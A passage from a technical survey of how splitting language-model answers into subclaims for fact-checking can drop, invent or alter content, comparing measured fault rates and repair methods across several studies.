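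GPT-4o wrote the full versions, judged the evidence and extracted the subclaims. Metropolitansky and Larson checked 80 of its outputs from the first step and accepted 76. In three of the other four, the model had added facts from outside the text, such as that conventional vehicles have internal combustion engines. Such errors could explain only a small part of the roughly 12%. Search noise and inherited mistakes could explain more, so the figure is better read as how often two wordings lead to different verdicts than as how often missing context causes wrong ones.

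### Invented and mistaken context

The verdict-change test left out subclaims that didn't follow from the original answer. Metropolitansky and Larson counted those separately by asking GPT-4o whether the sentence, the surrounding text and the user's question together entailed each subclaim. The share of subclaims that were not entailed was 0.8% for VeriScore, 3.4% for SAFE and 10.9% for the one-step DnDScore prompt (about 3,000 of its 27,717 subclaims). Bing Chat's answers cover many subjects, so the problem isn't limited to biographies.

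The most common causes were outside knowledge and invalid inference. One subclaim called the Curiosity rover "NASA's", which is true but appeared nowhere in the answer. Another described critics "present at the 1889 World's Fair" who disliked the Eiffel Tower, but the answer said only that the tower was the centrepiece of the fair and that some critics disliked it. A third was based on a misreading of "these technologies". The NASA detail would rarely affect a verdict, since most sources confirm it. Evidence that the critics attended the fair would be much harder to find, so a strict verifier could reject the subclaim even though it reports their opinion accurately.

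GPT-4o wrongly accepted all three of these subclaims, which come from a sample of 80 that the researchers labelled by hand. It also wrongly rejected two others in the sample. A model that adds plausible background when writing may also overlook such additions when judging, so the reported shares could be too low.

Huang and colleagues checked by hand the subclaims that two prompts produced from three answers giving medical advice. The FActScore prompt leaves out the text around each sentence. Of its 75 subclaims, 21 couldn't be understood alone, and 7 added something or distorted the meaning. The MedScore prompt includes the surrounding text. Of its 39 subclaims, 1 had an invented or distorted meaning, and none depended on missing context. Including more text therefore didn't lead to more invention in these answers. But the MedScore prompt also has instructions and examples aimed at these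 errors, so the improvement can't be attributed to context alone. Huang and colleagues report that existing methods for adding context did not adapt well to medical text.

*TriQua* used newer models and found that clearer subclaims can be slightly less faithful. Qwen3.5-397B split 200 GPT-4 answers on subjects such as business, psychology and virology. Qwen and GLM-5, another large open model, then judged whether each subclaim could stand alone and whether it followed from the source. The table gives Qwen's figure first and GLM-5's second.

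| Method | Stands alone | Follows from the source |
|---|---|---|
| VeriScore | 98.0% / 96.8% | 97.0% / 95.7% |
| TriQua | 95.4% / 94.2% | 98.5% / 98.1% |
| RefChecker | 91.3% / 92.4% | 92.9% / 90.6% |

A manual inspection found that some of VeriScore's subclaims included information that wasn't in the source. On biographies, more than 99% of its subclaims followed from the source, so this problem was larger on the harder material. But the gap between VeriScore and TriQua is only one to three percentage points, and the two judges agreed only moderately. The paper also doesn't give separate counts for failures from added context and failures from other changes in meaning.

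Even the simplest edit, replacing a pronoun, can introduce a mistake. Rykov, Ionov and colleagues (2026) tested this edit in *ENOKI* with FastCoref, a small program that finds the name a pronoun refers to. They ran their system with and without this step. The system splits answers using fixed grammatical rules and checks them for invented content with a small entailment model.

| Test | Measure | Without replacement | With replacement |
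|---|---|---|---|
| RAGTruth, marking the unsupported words | F1 | 27.9 | 30.9 |
| RAGTruth, classifying sentences | F1 | 63.5 | 65.0 |
| ANAH, classifying sentences | F1 | 63.8 | 65.0 |
| MuSHROOM, marking the unsupported words | F1 | 49.2 | 49.4 |
| PsiloQA, marking the unsupported words | F1 | 65.7 | 65.5 |
| HalluEntity, classifying names and phrases | AUROC | 76.4 | 75.8 |

Replacing pronouns with names helped on RAGTruth and ANAH, where sentences often depend on earlier ones. Rykov and colleagues suggest that the small losses on PsiloQA and HalluEntity came from wrong names, since sentences in those datasets usually name their subjects already. They didn't count the wrong replacements, and losses this small could be due to chance. Still, they left the step off by default. A large language model would probably choose the wrong name less often than FastCoref, but it can also add information,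 which a program that only replaces pronouns can't do.

*TriQua* also compares F1 scores for final verdicts across the three splitting methods, which preserve context to different degrees. Each claim came with its evidence, so no method had to search for it. The claims were short but complex, and the same model split and checked them.

| Model | Whole claim | TriQua | VeriScore | RefChecker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
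| Qwen3.5-397B | 86.2 | 85.9 | 83.6 | 81.1 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 87.6 | 83.5 | 82.5 | 81.5 |

RefChecker's plain triples, which have the least room for context, did worst with both models. TriQua attaches times, places and conditions to its triples and did best of the three, but it never beat the unsplit claim, which loses no context. It mainly erred by rejecting supported claims, because one failed part could cause the whole claim to be rejected. The researchers examined 50 errors from the smaller model, where the gap was widest, and traced most of them either to faulty or ambiguous labels in the dataset or to TriQua checking the attached details too strictly.

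## Inspections of subclaims for omissions and changed meaning

In these inspections, people or models compare the subclaims with the source text and classify the faults. This shows how often a decomposer drops, adds or changes something, which scores for final verdicts don't reveal. Inspection alone can't show how often these faults lead to wrong verdicts, because many are harmless.

### Four kinds of fault

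Hu and colleagues went looking for the harmful ones. They read cases in which their system had judged the unsplit text correctly but got it wrong after splitting, and they sorted the faults into four categories:

- **Omission:** the subclaims leave out a central assertion, an important detail, or a relation such as cause or contrast.
- **Ambiguity:** a subclaim contains an unclear pronoun, a vague phrase such as "the research", or an incomplete name.
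- **Over-splitting:** the subclaims repeat information or break simple facts into needless pieces.
- **Alteration:** a subclaim invents something or contradicts the source.

The paper gives examples of each fault but not the verdicts that followed, so the last column below is an inference. The subclaims are slightly shortened.

| Fault | Claim | Some of the subclaims | Likely wrong verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
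| Omission | Other countries have proved the US drug regulator wrong for withdrawing approval of hydroxychloroquine against COVID. | Other countries have proved something. The regulator withdrew approval of the drug. | Accepts the claim without testing its main point |
| Ambiguity | Robert Koch discovered the bacterium that causes tuberculosis in 1882. | The bacterium was discovered in 1882. | Rejects the claim if the search finds a different bacterium |
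| Over-splitting | An answer about a Russian fighter jet, the Su-57, opens with a chatbot's disclaimer. | I am an AI language model. I cannot make subjective statements. | Rejects the answer because no source supports the disclaimer |
| Alteration | Ferdinand Marcos and José Rizal founded the World Bank and the IMF. | Marcos did not found the World Bank. Rizal did not found the World Bank. | Accepts the false claim because each denial is true |

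The hydroxychloroquine subclaims all follow from the claim, so a test that looks only for unfaithful subclaims would find nothing wrong with them.

In the World Bank example, the decomposer seems to have corrected the claim instead of splitting it. The verifier can catch an error only if the decomposer leaves it in. Wanner and colleagues say explicitly that the decomposer should reproduce what a sentence asserts, and that only the verifier should check whether it is true.

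Ambiguous subclaims can also hide an error. Suppose the claim about Koch had named plague instead of tuberculosis. A system that checks subclaims separately could accept both "The bacterium causes plague" and "The bacterium was discovered by Robert Koch", because each is true of a different bacterium.

### What the counts show

Hu and colleagues then had GPT-4o count the faults in splits that the FActScore and VeriScore prompts produced on four datasets, two of short claims and two of long chatbot answers. The FActScore prompt over-split far more often, while the VeriScore prompt more often left out context. Over-splitting was common on both short and long texts. On short claims, the FActScore prompt also produced more ambiguity, which they attribute to splitting sentences that were already concise.

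The rest of the Su-57 answer mentions delays, budget constraints and concerns about the engine and stealth. It ends by adding that the jet's success will depend on its performance in combat and on the needs of the Russian military. The FActScore prompt turned this into eight subclaims, including "One factor is its performance in combat situations", which omits what the factor affects. VeriScore produced five clear subclaims that all name the aircraft, but none covers the last sentence.

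Whether VeriScore made a mistake here is debatable. Its prompt limits it to facts that outside sources could confirm, and a general remark about future success hardly qualifies. Hu and colleagues also describe listing the delays and the budget constraints separately as over-splitting, although these are different facts and VeriScore separated them too. The counts therefore depend partly on what one thinks a decomposer should do.

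They also depend on GPT-4o, which agreed with a human check on 83 of 100 splits. The categories overlap, and one worked example in GPT-4o's prompt, the split about the Arctic Ocean, counts as over-splitting, omission and alteration. Hu and colleagues publish the distribution as a chart without percentages, and it is best read as a broad contrast between the two prompts.

The categories came from cases where splitting made a correct verdict wrong, but GPT-4o counted faults whether or not they changed a verdict. The most common fault may therefore not be the most harmful. For example, repeating a true subclaim seldom leads to a rejection, but a single negation can reverse the verdict. The starting cases also leave out claims that splitting helped the system judge correctly, so they can't show whether those claims had the same kinds of fault without being misjudged.

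### Faithful subclaims and missing content

An inspection has to measure separately whether each subclaim follows from the source and how much of the source the subclaims capture. Metropolitansky and Larson give the example "The iconic American flag has 50 stars and 13 stripes." One possible split produces the subclaims that the flag is iconic and that it has numerous stars and stripes. Both subclaims follow from the sentence, but they omit the numbers. If the sentence had wrongly said 48 stars, checking these subclaims would not reveal the error.

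They used GPT-4o to run four decomposition methods on Bing Chat's answers and measured both properties. For coverage, GPT-4o first broke each sentence into small pieces of information, called elements, and labelled each one as checkable or not. It then judged whether the subclaims contained each element. DnD in the table is the one-step prompt from the DnDScore paper.

| Method | Subclaims that follow from the source | Checkable elements captured | Checkable sentences that yielded a subclaim | Uncheckable elements left out or only implied |
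|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claimify | 99.0% | 87.6% | 93.9% | 88.8% |
| VeriScore | 99.2% | 56.1% | 67.8% | 96.9% |
| SAFE | 96.6% | 87.4% | 99.5% | 26.2% |
| DnD | 89.1% | 92.2% | 99.6% | 19.5% |

VeriScore was the most faithful method but missed 44% of the checkable elements. Claimify missed 12%, and DnD missed the fewest, at 8%, but was the least faithful. If a text contains one false detail, and a decomposer is as likely to drop it as any other, these percentages are also the chances that the error never reaches the verifier.

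Most of VeriScore's omissions seem to come from skipping whole sentences. It extracted nothing from about a third of the sentences with checkable content. If those sentences contained an average number of elements, they would account for roughly three quarters of what it missed, and it would have captured about 83% of the elements in the sentences it processed, not far below SAFE's 88%.

People disagree about which sentences are checkable, though. Three annotators labelled the sentences, and their agreement was only 0.44 in the first practice round. It reached 0.72 in the final round, after they had discussed their differences. VeriScore uses a stricter standard than the annotators did, so some of its omissions are deliberate. Metropolitansky and Larson, who also designed Claimify, excluded from the coverage test any sentence that Claimify had set aside as too ambiguous to split.

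GPT-4o slightly overestimated how much information the subclaims covered. The researchers checked 806 of its judgements and disagreed with 25. In 24 of those, GPT-4o had marked information as covered when the subclaims didn't contain it. For example, it treated "Music can stimulate the release of brain chemicals" and "Dopamine is a brain chemical" as together establishing that music can release dopamine, but the music might release other brain chemicals instead.

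The lists of elements can have gaps too. For example, one sentence said that Google's policy of giving employees time for their own projects had led to Gmail, Google News and Google Maps, but GPT-4o's list left out this link. A decomposer that dropped the same link would lose no points, so this kind of measurement can miss an omission that matters to a fact-checker.

The rates in the first column also depend on who or what judges the subclaims. GPT-4o's labels differed from the researchers' own on 5 of 80 subclaims. A small entailment model's labels differed on 32 when its input was only the source sentence, and on 12 when the input also included the context and the question. With the sentence alone, the model failed to recognise a faithful subclaim because it couldn't link the pronoun "it" to the programming language Plankalkül.

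Before measuring faithfulness, Metropolitansky and Larson removed malformed subclaims such as "Yashoda suggested the playfully". These made up 2.25% of SAFE's output and less than 1% of every other method's. Counting them as faults would lower SAFE's faithfulness rate from 96.6% to about 94%.

### Two audits from 2026

In two newer studies, people inspected the output of more recent decomposers. Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs*, compare ways to predict, without outside evidence, which statements in a model's answer are false. To check the splitting step, two of the researchers read 410 subclaims that Gemini 2.5 Flash had written from 15 answers about people, chemical elements, scientific laws, nerves and mountains.

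They found one subclaim with an objective error (0.2%), 13 that could not stand alone (3.2%) and three pieces of information missing from the subclaims. With one error in a sample this small, the true error rate could plausibly be as high as about 1.4%. The material was also easy, since an answer listing facts about a mountain contains few arguments or disputed opinions.

*VetScore* covers harder material, namely answers to veterinary questions. Gemini 3 Flash split 1,200 passages, most of them about a sentence long, into 4,986 subclaims. The 11 faulty splits in the researchers' sample of 120 fall into four groups:

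- Five slightly changed the meaning.
- Three did not split the passage fully.
- Two left a reference such as a pronoun unresolved.
- One contained uninformative subclaims.

Inspectors of the *VetScore* subclaims found no invented or omitted content. The decomposer could read all the preceding text back to the last heading. Its prompt did not ask it to skip uncheckable statements, because such filtering could discard something important in a medical answer.

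Bouchard and colleagues counted faults by subclaim, while *VetScore* counted them by passage, with about four subclaims in each. If each faulty passage had one bad subclaim, *VetScore*'s rate would be about 2% of subclaims. The 17 faults that Bouchard and colleagues found come to about 4% of subclaims, and most concern missing context rather than wrong content.

These rates are much lower than DnD's 10.9% rate of unfaithful subclaims, but the texts, prompts and standards all differ, so better models are only one possible reason. Both teams were also inspecting their own systems.

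### Rewording that changes the meaning

The five shifts of meaning in *VetScore* suggest that rewording can cause errors distinct from omission and added context. A decomposer usually has to reword, because a fragment such as "including delays" is not a sentence. When it adds the missing subject and verb, it can change the meaning while keeping the topic and most of the words.

Of the rewordings below, GPT-4o produced the one about light, and the grammatical parser that Wanner and colleagues tested produced the one about civil rights. The other rewordings are invented, and the original wordings are shortened or supplied for illustration.

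| Change | Original | Rewording | Possible reason for a wrong rejection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lost hedge | The drug may cause drowsiness. | The drug causes drowsiness. | It affects only a few patients. |
| Lost attribution | Einstein recognised that light always travels at a constant speed. | Light always travels at a constant speed. | Light slows down in glass. |
| Wider scope | Sales fell in Norway. | Sales fell. | Worldwide sales rose. |
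| Changed tense | The museum was free in 2019. | The museum is free. | It now charges for entry. |
| Changed quantity | The star can spin up to 600 times a second. | The star spins 600 times a second. | It usually spins more slowly. |
| Shift of sense | She campaigned for civil rights. | Rights are civil. | No source supports the sentence. |

GPT-4o wrote the sentence about light while preparing the list of elements for the coverage test, so a step meant to help measure faults introduced one. The sentence turned one person's view into a general statement about physics.

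The parser's mistake shows that restricting vocabulary isn't enough to prevent changes in meaning. The parser could use only words from the original sentence and short additions such as "is" and "are". But "civil" has a special meaning in "civil rights", which it loses when it stands alone after a verb.

A system can reword a sentence carefully. In an example similar to the one about the star, Claimify removed "mind blowing", which was an opinion, but kept "can" and "up to", which determined what the sentence asserted.

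All the rewordings in the table can make a system reject a true claim. Weaker wording can make it accept a misleading one. A sample sentence in the guidelines for Metropolitansky and Larson's annotators calls John Smith "instrumental" in numerous renewable energy initiatives and credits him with a "pivotal role" in a project. According to the guidelines, the checkable part is that he is involved in such initiatives and played a role in the project. This version follows from the original and removes matters of opinion. But if Smith had merely attended one meeting, the original would be misleading because it exaggerates his role, and the weaker version might still pass.

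Some sentences are ambiguous, so the decomposer has to choose a meaning. Metropolitansky and Larson discuss a sentence that begins "According to CNN", praises solar power and ends by saying that it could dominate the US grid within ten years. CNN may have made that prediction, or the writer may have added it. A subclaim that credits CNN would need different evidence from one that doesn't. Either could be a correct paraphrase, but the system can't check the sentence properly without knowing which one the writer meant.

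How often rewording changes the meaning is uncertain. *VetScore* reports five cases, 4% of the passages inspected, but with a sample of that size the true rate could be anywhere from about 1% to 9%. Metropolitansky and Larson's entailment rates don't separate changes in meaning from invented context or faulty inference, and they miss weakened wording because a weaker statement still follows from the source.

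### The same meaning but a different result

A rewording can also change the verdict without changing the meaning. The fault then lies with the verifier or the search engine, not the decomposer. One could measure this by giving the verifier two statements that entail each other, with the same evidence for both, and comparing the verdicts. One would also run each wording more than once, because a model can give different answers to the same input.

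In the DnDScore study, the verifier sometimes accepted a subclaim only after a name replaced a pronoun, even though the prompt already identified the person. Such changes affected somewhat under 8% of all verdicts. But the study doesn't report how often the verifier gave different verdicts on identical text.

*VetScore* did measure changes between repeated runs, by running nine judging models five times each on the same subclaims and excerpts. The open mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of their network for each word, were relatively inconsistent. Gemma 4 31B and all the commercial models were much more stable. Researchers who tested rewording with one of the inconsistent models could easily mistake random variation for an effect of the wording.

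Different verifiers also disagree about identical text. Bouchard and colleagues had GPT-4o recheck subclaims that Gemini 2.5 Flash had judged against Wikipedia, half as correct and half as incorrect. The two models disagreed on 8% to 11% of the subclaims, depending on which model had written the answers, far more than the 0.2% in which the researchers found an objective error. They disagreed on 15% to 19% of whole sentences, so splitting made the statements easier to judge consistently.

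Search engines can be even more sensitive to wording. When Metropolitansky and Larson reused SAFE's method of writing search queries, most queries contained quotation marks, which limit a search to the exact phrase. These searches often returned nothing, so the researchers removed the marks. An exact-phrase search for a faithful paraphrase is likely to miss a relevant page that uses different words. If the search returns nothing, a strict verifier would treat the subclaim as unsupported.

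Turning a faithful subclaim into a question can create a similar problem. In an example from Bouchard and colleagues, a sentence lists Katherine Ryan's professions as comedian, writer, presenter, actress and singer. The subclaim "Katherine Ryan was an actor" is accurate. But if a system asks what her profession was, "comedian" is also correct, and a system that checks answers for consistency could treat the difference as a sign of error. Asking whether she was an actor avoids this but puts the answer in the question.

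The effect on performance may be large. Bouchard and colleagues tested methods that ask a model such questions repeatedly and measure how consistent the answers are. On biographies, the best of these methods had an AUROC between 0.62 and 0.65 for telling true subclaims from false ones, where 0.5 is chance. Comparing each subclaim directly with newly generated versions of the biography gave 0.72 to 0.79. The two approaches differ in more than the wording, but the researchers also read the atomic subclaims and confirmed that many make poor questions.

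### When rare faults matter

If a share *f* of subclaims is unfaithful and the faults are independent, the chance that at least one of a text's *n* subclaims is unfaithful is 1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ. The table applies this formula to four of the rates above, for a short claim with four subclaims and for a biography with 35.

| Source of the rate | Unfaithful subclaims | At least one in 4 | At least one in 35 |
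|---|---|---|---|
| Bouchard and colleagues' audit | 0.2% | 1% | 8% |
| Claimify | 1.0% | 4% | 30% |
| SAFE | 3.4% | 13% | 70% |
| DnD | 10.9% | 37% | 98% |

Many of these faults would not affect the result, because the added or changed detail may be true and easy to confirm. But if one in five faults made the verifier reject the subclaim, a rule that requires support for every subclaim would reject 21% of completely accurate biographies split with SAFE and 54% of those split with DnD, even if the verifier made no other mistakes. Faults tend to cluster in difficult passages, which would lower these figures somewhat.

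Ambiguous subclaims add to the risk. Bouchard and colleagues audited 15 answers and found 13 subclaims that could not be understood on their own, almost one per answer. Such subclaims are most likely to cause errors in an open web search.

Correcting the faulty *VetScore* splits changed the affected scores by an average of only 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1, and by more than 0.1 in just three passages. Since most splits had no fault, the faults would hardly change the mean score of many answers. They could change which passages a system flags for scoring below a fixed threshold, but only among passages with scores close to that threshold.

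Bouchard and colleagues directly compared the two ways of combining results. When they used the lowest confidence score in an answer instead of the average, the correlation with the answer's accuracy fell by 0.10 to 0.17. The comparison favours the average because they defined accuracy as the share of subclaims that were correct. They add that the lowest score may still be better in high-risk uses, where a single unsupported statement matters. A changed dose or a lost "not" would also do the most damage in those uses.

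Even small faults in decomposition can bias a comparison between models. Wanner and colleagues point out that a score such as FActScore counts every unsupported subclaim against the model that wrote the text, including those the decomposer got wrong. If the decomposer makes equally many mistakes on every model's text, all the scores fall by a similar amount and the ranking stays the same. But the decomposer has more chances to drop a hedge or widen a claim's scope when a model writes long, qualified sentences than when it writes short, plain ones, so a model that writes long, qualified sentences could receive a lower score for equally accurate text.

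## Tests of methods meant to prevent these errors

A system can check its subclaims before using them, restrict how freely the decomposer rewrites, or train the decomposer to suit its verifier. Researchers have tested each approach, mostly with models from 2025 or earlier. Leaving a claim whole also avoids these errors, so the most useful tests compare each method with checking whole claims as well as with faulty splitting.

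### Dropping unfaithful subclaims

The simplest check is to ask a model whether the source text entails each subclaim, and to drop any it does not entail. Wanner and colleagues found that the source sentence supported about 97% of the subclaims produced with the FActScore prompt, which suggests that this filter would drop about one subclaim per biography, compared with about four for the grammatical parser.

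Dropping an invented subclaim can prevent a wrong rejection. But a filter can't restore what the decomposer left out, and every faithful subclaim it wrongly drops becomes a new omission. GPT-4o wrongly rejected two faithful subclaims in the sample of 80 that Metropolitansky and Larson labelled by hand. At the rates they report for the four methods, it would reject only about three of 80 subclaims in total. A filter built on GPT-4o might therefore discard more faithful subclaims than unfaithful ones, though the sample is far too small to be sure.

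One of the two rejected subclaims was that people in Spain first considered flamenco vulgar and later saw it as a symbol of national identity. The answer supported this, but in separate sentences. Metropolitansky and Larson had a similar problem in their own evaluation. They suggest having the model rewrite a statement that fails the check instead of discarding it, but they did not test this.

### Asking a model to repair the split

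Hu and colleagues supplied a model with descriptions of the faults they had found in earlier splits. The model reasoned about a new split, named its faults and revised the subclaims accordingly. GPT-4o-mini was the verifier. The table gives balanced accuracy in per cent.

| Dataset | Splitting prompt | Before repair | After repair | Whole input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ClaimDecomp | FActScore | 58.1 | 58.6 | 58.4 |
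| ClaimDecomp | VeriScore | 59.4 | 59.9 | 58.4 |
| FELM | FActScore | 57.9 | 67.0 | 65.3 |
| FELM | VeriScore | 67.3 | 68.3 | 65.3 |
| BingChat | FActScore | 49.9 | 56.7 | 54.6 |
| BingChat | VeriScore | 54.2 | 55.2 | 54.6 |

Repairing the splits improved results in all six comparisons, but most of the nine-point gain on FELM made up for the points lost by splitting. The repaired splits also scored higher than the unsplit inputs every time, by 0.2 to 3.0 points. FELM has 184 answers, so three points there is about six answers.

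The scores imply that repair made the verifier better at distinguishing supported from unsupported answers on FELM. It accepted 72 of the 99 supported answers, up from 47, and 33 of the 85 unsupported ones, up from 27. On BingChat, repair mostly made the verifier more lenient. With the FActScore prompt, it had accepted about one in six of both the supported and the unsupported answers. After repair, it accepted 84% of the supported answers and 70% of the unsupported ones.

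Hu and colleagues don't report how many subclaims remained after repair, so the gain may have come only from merging fragments. GPT-4o-mini wrote the original splits, and GPT-4o diagnosed the faults in the earlier analysis. If GPT-4o also did the repairs, some of the gain may come from using a stronger model. Having GPT-4o split the text again without the list of faults would have tested this.

### Whether repeated repair settles

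*CREDENCE* applies fixed rules before using a language model to make corrections. A grammatical parser looks for joined clauses, and other programs look for missing names, dates and numbers. An embedding model, which represents sentences as lists of numbers to compare their meanings, flags near-duplicates. The rules then divide the joined clauses, put back the missing details and delete the duplicates. If the result still fails, the decomposer rewrites it once.

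The paper argues that the rules must eventually stop changing the split. A split that starts with *k* places to divide and *d* pairs of duplicates needs at most *k* + *d* passes, because each pass removes at least one of these and creates none. This assumes that the parser is perfect and that dividing a sentence never creates a new near-duplicate. In tests on 8,800 splits, a second pass never improved anything.

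A split may still have faults after the repair rules stop changing it. On 1,000 Wikipedia sentences, 6.6% of Qwen3-8B's subclaims still joined several assertions after the rules ran, almost the same share as before. On a set of social-media-style sentences, the share fell from 8.7% to 4.0%, but the researchers built that set with the same splitting logic as the repair rules.

When a model repairs its own splits, it can undo a good one. On the social-media-style set, about 4% of self-repair calls increased the share of compound subclaims. In one case, the original split had correctly separated a vaccine's effect on symptoms from the number of volunteers it was tested on. During repair, the model joined them again with "which was tested on 3,200 volunteers".

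The risk depends on the model. On news sentences, self-repair raised the share of compound subclaims from 5.2% to 8.9% for Phi-3-mini, which has 3.8 billion parameters, but lowered it from 7.4% to 5.3% for Qwen3-8B. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, self-repair barely changed the share of compound subclaims, but the share of names, dates and numbers kept in the subclaims rose from 84% to nearly 100%.

Some of the most harmful faults pass all the checks. The decomposition prompt includes an instruction to split "A because B" into A and B, which deliberately removes the causal link. In an example from the paper, a website went offline because a database crashed at 09:18 UTC. The two subclaims preserve every name and number, but a system that checks them would accept the original claim even if the crash hadn't caused the outage. The checks also don't cover invented facts.

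Deleting duplicates risks removing distinct claims. For example, "John Smith chaired the committee" and "John Smith approved the resolution" can have a similarity of 0.94, above the deletion threshold of 0.92. The paper reports that such false alarms make up 0.1% of flagged pairs, but this figure comes from a manual check of only 200 pairs, in which a single false alarm would be 0.5%.

*CREDENCE* also reports final verdicts, with Qwen3-8B as both decomposer and verifier. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

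| Dataset | Whole claim | *CREDENCE* split | FActScore split |
|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER | 89.8 | 90.0 | 80.9 |
| PubHealth | 68.8 | 69.9 | 68.6 |
| LIAR-PLUS | 51.1 | 67.0 | 58.3 |
| SciFact | 54.1 | 79.9 | 75.4 |
| COVID-Fact | 69.1 | 71.2 | 49.4 |

The gain on SciFact is less impressive than it looks because evidence refutes 124 of the dataset's 188 claims. A system that always answered "refuted" would score 66%, well above the result for whole claims. The paper first describes its aggregation rule as a majority vote, and later as a rule that refutes a claim if any subclaim is refuted. The second rule would fit the paper's explanation that splitting exposes a single false part. It would also raise accuracy on SciFact just by refuting more claims, though that alone could not bring accuracy to 79.9%.

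These results are for the whole method. The paper doesn't compare verdicts from repaired and unrepaired splits, so we can't tell whether the repair step caused the gains.

### Scoring a split automatically

*CREDENCE* proposes Semantic-F1, a way to judge splits without running a full fact-check. It compares the subclaims with a reference split. Precision is the average similarity between each subclaim and the closest one in the reference, and recall is the average similarity between each reference subclaim and the closest one in the split being judged. Unlike a measure based on shared words, Semantic-F1 can score a paraphrase highly.

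Semantic-F1 scores average 15 to 32 points higher than word-overlap scores, depending on the dataset, but higher scores don't make the metric more accurate. When people compared 82 pairs of splits, its scores matched the majority's judgment on 45 and contradicted it on 34, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.22).

It can also give a better split a lower score. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.869 on the Wikipedia sentences, below Qwen3-8B's 0.904, which the paper attributes to Gemini replacing pronouns that the reference had kept. Similar sentences can need opposite verdicts. Two SciFact claims in the paper differ only in whether a gene variant is "delaying" or "causing" the loss of nerve cells, but one is true and the other false.

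According to *CREDENCE*, DecMetrics (2025) uses an entailment model to measure completeness, correctness and semantic entropy (roughly, how much meanings vary). Entailment should be better at detecting a reversed meaning, but the entailment model's mistakes will also make such a measure less accurate.

### Refusing to split ambiguous sentences

Other remedies try to prevent faults from arising in the first place. Claimify, Metropolitansky and Larson's method, processes each sentence in three stages:

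1. **Selection** keeps the checkable content. For example, it keeps the statement that Islamic calligraphy developed various styles and drops the remark that this reflects the creativity of Islamic civilisation.
2. **Disambiguation** looks for unclear references and for grammar that allows several readings. The model resolves these only if a group of readers would probably agree on the meaning.
3. **Decomposition** writes subclaims that can stand alone.

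In one example sentence, AI "has advanced renewable energy and sustainable agriculture at Company A and Company B". This could mean that both companies did both things or that each did one. If the context describes Company A building solar panels and Company B reducing farms' water use, Claimify can choose the second reading, but if it describes both as "environmental pioneers", Claimify extracts nothing from the sentence.

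Refusing an unclear sentence keeps the system from checking a statement that the writer may never have made, but it also discards the clear parts of the sentence. Claimify refused a sentence that calls nuclear power a carbon-free source of electricity, because the heading "Small modular nuclear reactors" left it unclear whether the sentence was only about those reactors. If a refused sentence is false, the system may accept the whole text unless it reports the sentence as unchecked.

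The coverage test excluded the sentences Claimify refused, but the published totals give a rough estimate of how much including them would lower coverage. Bing Chat's answers contained 6,490 sentences, of which about 8% were fragments, references or other invalid text. After removing these and the refusals, 5,900 remained, so Claimify refused roughly 1% of the valid sentences. If the refused sentences had as much checkable content as other factual sentences, counting them as missed would lower Claimify's coverage from 87.6% to about 86%. The drop could be larger for political speech or social media posts, which may be ambiguous more often.

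Metropolitansky and Larson did not measure how accurately Claimify detects ambiguity. Claimify is also slower than a single prompt because it generates three outputs each for selection and disambiguation, continues only if at least two succeed, and then generates the subclaims. VeriScore needs one output per sentence.

Claimify puts inferred context in brackets, as in "John [a celebrity] has called for peace [in the Middle East]". A verifier could use the brackets to treat an unconfirmed detail differently from an unconfirmed claim. Metropolitansky and Larson didn't test whether this improves verdicts. They report that Claimify did best in the verdict-change test, but its lead over VeriScore was 1.2 to 2.3 percentage points and was not statistically significant with Bing.

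### Copying claims word for word

A stricter approach forbids paraphrasing. *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection* (Oukelmoun, Semmar and De Chalendar, 2026) presents HallDetect, which checks a generated text against its source document. HallDetect prompts the model that splits the text to copy each claim exactly, even if the claim seems wrong. This should stop the model from correcting an error before the verifier checks it.

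The prompt also specifies "standalone sentences exactly as stated", but a sentence often can't be both standalone and exact. For example, an exact copy of "He opposed the plan" doesn't show who "he" is. A sentence with several facts also can't be split without adding words. In the paper's worked example, the three extracted claims are the three unsplit sentences of the summary.

HallDetect then divides the source document into 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 pieces, which gives up to 31 passages of different lengths. A small entailment model compares each claim with every passage, and the claim's score is

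highest probability of entailment − highest probability of contradiction.

The two probabilities can come from different passages. If any claim scores zero or less, HallDetect flags the whole text. This makes an unresolved pronoun especially risky, because "He opposed the plan" will seem false if any passage describes another man supporting it. Oukelmoun and colleagues call such false contradictions the main bottleneck.

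HallDetect was tested with compressed versions of three models from 2024, each with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The table gives F1 for detecting unfaithful texts, with the range across the three models.

| Dataset | Whole text | HallDetect |
|---|---|---|
| QAGS (news summaries) | 63.8 | 73.4–77.1 |
| FalseSum (altered summaries) | 46.5 | 67.8–73.1 |
| TofuEval (dialogue summaries) | 28.6 | 33.3–36.2 |
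| PubMedQA (medical answers) | 42.9 | 45.5–67.2 |

On QAGS, HallDetect found at least 96% of the unfaithful summaries, whereas checking whole texts found 52%. But 36% to 42% of its warnings were false alarms, compared with 17% for whole texts.

The comparison doesn't show that splitting caused the gain, because the whole-text version compared each summary with the source document as a single passage. Searching 31 passages for a contradiction could have raised recall even if the summaries hadn't been split. Oukelmoun and colleagues acknowledge this problem. They also didn't compare copied claims with rewritten ones, so the benefit of exact copying is unknown. The system is also limited to ten claims per text, so parts of a long answer may go unchecked.

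### Learning when to split

The remaining remedies fit the split to the verifier. Lu, Ziems and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification*, found that verifiers are most confident at different levels of detail. They define a claim's atomicity as

atomicity = log₂(number of facts),

so a single fact has an atomicity of 0, two facts have 1 and four have 2. (On this scale, a lower number means a more finely split claim.) With retrieved evidence, an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model was most confident about single facts, while a 3-billion-parameter T5 model trained for fact-checking was most confident about groups of four.

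DyDecomp trains a small network to decide, based on the current list of subclaims, whether to split the next one. If so, a language model divides that subclaim in two and the verifier judges the parts. The process ends when the network decides not to split any of the remaining subclaims.

The network learns by *reinforcement learning*, which makes decisions more likely if they earn a reward. Lu and colleagues had no correct labels for newly written subclaims, so they rewarded confidence instead:

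confidence = |P(true) − P(false)|

reward = average confidence in the parts − confidence in the subclaim before splitting

Suppose the verifier gives a subclaim a 60% chance of being true and a 40% chance of being false, so its confidence is 0.2. If DyDecomp splits the subclaim in two and the verifier's confidence in the parts is 0.5 and 0.7, DyDecomp receives a reward of 0.4. It receives this reward even if the verifier is wrong about both parts.

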